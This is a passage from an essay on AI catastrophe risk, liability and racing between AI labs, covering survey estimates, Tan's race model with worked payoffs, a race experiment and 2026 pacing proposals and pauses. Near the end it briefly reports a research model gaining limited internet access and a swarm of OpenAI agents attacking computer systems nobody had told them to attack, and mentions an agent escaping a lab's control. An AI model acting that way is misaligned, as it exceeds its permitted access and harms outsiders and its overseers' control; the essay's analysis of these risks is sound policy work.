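| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks without new safeguards, and at least 5% for all 24 even with them. Adding these figures together could count the same disaster more than once, because the risks overlap.

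In the survey, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to civilization that is hard to measure, such as the loss of democracy. At $10 million per life, a million deaths are a hundred times as costly as a $100 billion loss. Practical safeguards reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $10 billion on average if the experts were thinking of the financial threshold, and $1 trillion if they were thinking of a million deaths.

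The estimates are also of little use for judging the risk of extinction, which is the risk in Jones's model. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3%. They also report that tournament estimates for much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. In both versions of Jones's model, a 3% risk is worth taking in return for very rapid growth, though it is only slightly below the limit when γ is 2. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check any of these numbers against, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

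The experts did agree on a mismatch between who is at risk and who can prevent the harm. They rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable. But they gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention. This supports the argument's third premise, since the people most exposed to the harm have the least power to refuse it.

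If practical safeguards exist, as the experts believe, the benefits to outsiders may justify choosing the bold plan, but they give no reason to skip a cheap precaution that leaves those benefits intact. The safety test in the example costs 12 and saves outsiders 25 on average, whether customers receive nothing from the new technology or 98% of its value. A company that can pay only 300 still skips the test under strict liability. The choice is harder when a precaution takes time, because a delay that costs the company 12 in lost profit could deprive its customers of benefits worth far more.

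## How competition between labs changes the effect of bearing losses

A safety precaution that takes time gives rivals a chance to get ahead, so a lab might skip the precaution even if it would suffer from any resulting damage. Sharing in losses normally makes people careful because caution protects them. But in a race, a cautious lab could lose the market to a rival and still suffer from a disaster that rival causes.

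### A race in which a disaster strikes everyone

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began the formal study of this problem with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which argued that intense competition leads AI developers to give up safety for speed. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), Tan makes the stronger claim that developers may race even if a disaster would hurt them badly, and that making the disaster worse does not slow them down.

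In Tan's model, two players are close to building AGI, meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to two labs. The player who deploys AGI first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each player D, whoever deployed the system. On average, the leader receives

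(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower receives

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both formulas. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a player would rather lead or follow.

Suppose the leader pays 10 and wins a prize of 100 if there is no disaster, while the follower pays and wins nothing. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each player 1,000. On average, the leader loses 20 and the follower loses 100, so each player would prefer to lead, although together they lose 120. If the disaster instead costs each player 2,000, the leader loses 120 and the follower loses 200, so leading is still better by 80.

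In this example, a player without a rival would deploy only for a prize above about 122, but a player with a rival would deploy for any prize above about 11. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose by doing so. Doubling the damage widens the region, because the upper limit rises to about 233 and the lower limit doesn't change.

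Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where holding back protects a country in a way that waiting does not in the AGI model. A country that does not launch its missiles can expect to survive, so the threat of greater destruction gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

### Why the leader would have to owe 2D

Liability can slow the race because it falls only on the leader. Ordinary compensation would make the leader pay D for the damage to the other player. With its own loss of D, it would then bear the full 2D, which would be enough to make a player without a rival choose well.

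In the race, the leader's decision to deploy depends on the payment it would owe after a disaster, but not on its own loss from the disaster. If that payment were 1,000, players would still deploy for any prize above about 122. But the two players would lose 2,000 in total in a disaster, so together they gain only if the prize is above about 233. The payment must be 2,000, or 2D, for the leader to deploy only when the two players together gain.

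Tan accepts that nobody could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and that nobody would be left to collect the money after the worst catastrophes. The proposed solution is for a developer to put up money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. Tan's formula for 2D assumes that the developer pays only after a disaster. In the example, forfeiting 200 for certain has the same effect as a 10% chance of owing 2,000.

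The rule also has to change for companies, because Tan's total includes only damage to the two players, and a disaster caused by a lab would mostly hurt the public. The lab would have to owe an amount equal to everyone's harm, including its own. This is only slightly more than full compensation for outsiders, because a lab and its owners would suffer a tiny part of the harm from a global disaster. So liability large enough to restrain a lab without rivals should be almost large enough to restrain one in a race.

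This no longer holds if a lab that loses the race also loses its existing business. Suppose the leader succeeds 90% of the time, and the follower then loses an additional 150. Leading is now worth 215 more than following, so an expected payment of 200 no longer deters a lab from leading. Tan also warns that a developer might accept even a very large penalty to avoid being dominated by its rival.

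Tan therefore suggests combining liability with an agreement to share the prize. In the original example, waiting becomes the better choice only if the follower receives more than 44% of the prize. Several labs already earn billions of dollars from AI, so second place is clearly worth something, but a 30% share would not stop the race in that example.

### If the rival might also wait

Tan's comparison assumes that one player will deploy. The table uses the same numbers but allows both players to wait. If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to lead, and only the leader bears the cost. Each figure is one player's average result.

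| Damage to each player | Rival deploys: deploy too | Rival deploys: wait | Rival waits: deploy | Rival waits: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −10 | −50 | 30 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −60 | −100 | −20 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −160 | −200 | −120 | 0 |

If the rival deploys, deploying too is better by 40 in every row, as Tan's result implies. But a player who expects the rival to wait will also wait if the size of the disaster is above 800, because deploying would create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

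A player then deploys only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to deploy. It must put that chance above one in three when the damage is 1,000, and above three in four when the damage is 2,000. Greater shared damage can therefore deter players who have some trust in each other.

Tan cites a 2025 study for the research organization RAND, in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon similarly found that both sides can stably choose safety if the harm from a disaster is greater than the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, whereas players in an ongoing race assume that their rival will keep going. A formula can't settle this disagreement because it is about what labs believe.

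Trust is harder to maintain among several labs. Suppose the damage is 1,000 and a lab thinks each rival has a 20% chance of deploying. The lab prefers to wait if it has one rival but narrowly prefers to deploy if it has two, because the chance that at least one of them deploys is then 36%.

Tan's result also requires the danger to be the same however many systems the players deploy. If each system brought its own 10% risk, a lab that joined its rival would raise the total chance of disaster from 10% to 19%. With damage of 1,000, this would add 90 to the lab's expected loss, more than it could gain by joining the race, so it would do better to wait. The assumption of separate risks probably fits accidents such as an AI agent escaping one lab's control better than it fits a single system taking over the world.

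Labs may also disagree about who is safer, and if each believes it is the safest, at most one can be right. If a lab thinks its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 15% chance, it expects that leading would cut the chance of losing D by 5 percentage points. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium. It is worth 50 when D is 1,000 and 100 when D is 2,000, so the labs most worried about disaster have the strongest reason to hurry.

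According to Tan, reliable monitoring would help a lab that was far ahead, because the lab could see that it had time for more safety work. But monitoring could also cause a lab to rush near the end, when it learned that its rival was about to finish.

### How people behave in a laboratory race

In Tan's model, a disaster hurts both players equally. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied what people do when the risk is entirely their own. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race.

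In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points: 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

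Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only this maximum differed between groups. The last two columns of the table show what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race against an opponent who always chose Unsafe.

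| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Points from always choosing Unsafe too | Points from always choosing Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 56% | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 56% | 7 | 5 |

Participants still chose the unsafe option more than half of the time when doing so could lose them almost everything. At the highest risk level, 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 50% chance of losing all their earnings. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and those who disliked risk in a separate test did not choose Safe more often, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects before the experiment.

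The game's rules may explain why it made so little difference whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. At both levels, a player scored more by being slightly less safe than the opponent. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds won outright and carried a ninth of the maximum risk. That choice was worth about 103 points at the 60% level and 99 at the 90% level, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

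People were more careless in the 10% group, but the experimenters added this group after seeing the first results. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Nationality did not predict people's choices, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

The opponent's behavior mattered more than the size of the risk. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

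The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level, that chance would fall to 43% one step ahead and rise to about 57% one step behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left participants' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

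The experiment is some evidence that bearing their own losses would not be enough to make companies careful. But every participant had a rival, and choosing Unsafe earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did, so people playing alone for the same rewards might have taken just as many risks. The players also could not talk to each other or agree on rules, and they risked a small bonus they had not yet received rather than a business they had spent years building.

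### Labs that want everyone to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of rival AI labs published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) describes the aim as having tools ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary.

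In the open letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees gave competition as a reason for needing help, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to act alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called on labs to coordinate to survive.

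In February, Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate (Fortune, 2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors pressed ahead. His reasoning matches Tan's model, in which waiting does not reduce the danger if the rival will create it anyway.

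According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, Anthropic published a proposal in June for a global agreement to slow AI development, with a way to check that competitors were complying. Such an agreement would move labs to the right-hand side of the payoff table, where each can wait because it expects the others to. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

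Amodei made a fuller proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

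Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and alone. Amodei said the second would need the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support. The first step probably reduces a lab's lead much less than training its models more slowly would. A lab that fears its rivals would be expected to act this way, taking precautions alone when they give up little of its lead and making the rest conditional on other labs taking them too. This also fits Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, in which the evaluators are the only part of the plan that the company will adopt alone.

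Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. He clearly thinks the shared danger is large, yet his company continues to develop AI. He may believe that rivals would create the same danger without Anthropic, that Anthropic makes it smaller, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

Amodei (2026) makes the second of these arguments in his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, and that Anthropic can lead others to be more careful. He describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

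If he is right, competition for staff can reward safety as well as speed. The evidence is his own account, and this incentive probably works best for practices that attract good researchers without delaying products much. He also acknowledged a conflict in the strategy, because a lab has more influence over others when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### OpenAI's two pauses

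OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, even though no agreement obliged its rivals to do the same. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November).

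A lab that thought any delay would make it lose the race would not have paused training. The pauses show that OpenAI would accept a delay of at least a couple of weeks, but not that it would accept a delay of a year. A company can also keep selling its existing models while training is paused.

The danger that led to the September pause also differed from the one in Tan's model. It came from OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI could reduce it by stopping, whatever other labs did. An escaped model could also have hurt OpenAI more than other labs, by damaging its reputation and computers or leading to lawsuits. The pause therefore fits the idea that labs are careful when they would bear a large part of the loss. It is weaker evidence about how they treat risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

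Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new liability or a sharing of the prize. Amodei's September essay is partial evidence against this. He wrote that two things had convinced him that pacing was needed, and one was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, yet he urged every frontier lab to act as if it had happened to them, and Anthropic accepted outside evaluators. A change in the speed of development would be stronger evidence, but Amodei thought that would require coordination.

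### Calls for pacing as protection for the leaders

The companies asking for a slowdown could profit from one, because the leading lab keeps its lead if every lab has to slow down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made his proposal, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

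In arguing for pacing, Amodei wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies may need that assurance before they agree, since few would join a plan that let competitors overtake them. But a market leader would also want a rule that preserved its advantage.

Support from other labs counts somewhat against this explanation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, as Karpf notes, even though a company that is behind has more to lose from a rule that preserves the current ranking. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, also reports backing from major developers and a mixed reaction from policymakers. Still, these companies are all established and could benefit from rules that made it harder for newcomers to enter. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move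 to Slow AI*, calls such agreement between the major labs rare and notes that other forces are still pushing for acceleration.

Amodei's November proposal relies less on self-policing. It calls for laws to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and to limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He also wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If outsiders can confirm how much Anthropic gave up, such sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than a request for rules that bind everyone.

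### Separating rivalry from unpaid harm

The example with damage of 1,000 to each player shows how rivalry and unpaid harm interact. In the table, the prize is again 100.

| What a lab bears if its system causes a disaster | No rival | A rival that will deploy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deploys | Deploys |
| Its own damage of 1,000 | Waits | Deploys |
| Its own damage and a payment of 2,000 | Waits | Waits |

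A lab that bears none of the losses takes the risk with or without a rival, while one that bears its own damage takes it only because of the rival. Either removing the rival or making the lab pay enough for the harm would stop the second lab, so its risk-taking can't be divided into a share caused by rivalry and a share caused by unpaid harm.

Most of the harm a frontier model could cause would fall on people outside the company, which puts labs near the top row. Lab leaders who call for a slower pace place themselves in the middle row, because they say they would slow down if others did. If they are sincere, competition keeps them from slowing down. If they mainly want to protect their lead, the fact that outsiders would bear most of the harm is enough to explain how fast they release models, and an agreement among labs would reduce the danger much less than they suggest.

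Heavy spending on computing depends more on rivalry and optimism about demand than on passing losses to others, because shareholders of the large cloud companies already bear most of the losses.

A lab with a long lead would be a useful test of why labs move fast. A lab that moves fast because it fears rivals should spend part of its lead on safety once it knows that nobody can catch up soon, but one that does so because others would bear the harm should keep going at the same speed. No lab has clearly had such a lead yet. Karpf says Anthropic was ahead in September, but Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

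A legal speed limit for all labs would be a clearer test because it would weaken the rivalry without changing how losses are divided. Labs that had been racing reluctantly would have little reason to fight the limit and might use the extra time for safety work. But labs that gained from speed and bore little of the harm would train as fast as the limit allowed and lobby to raise it.
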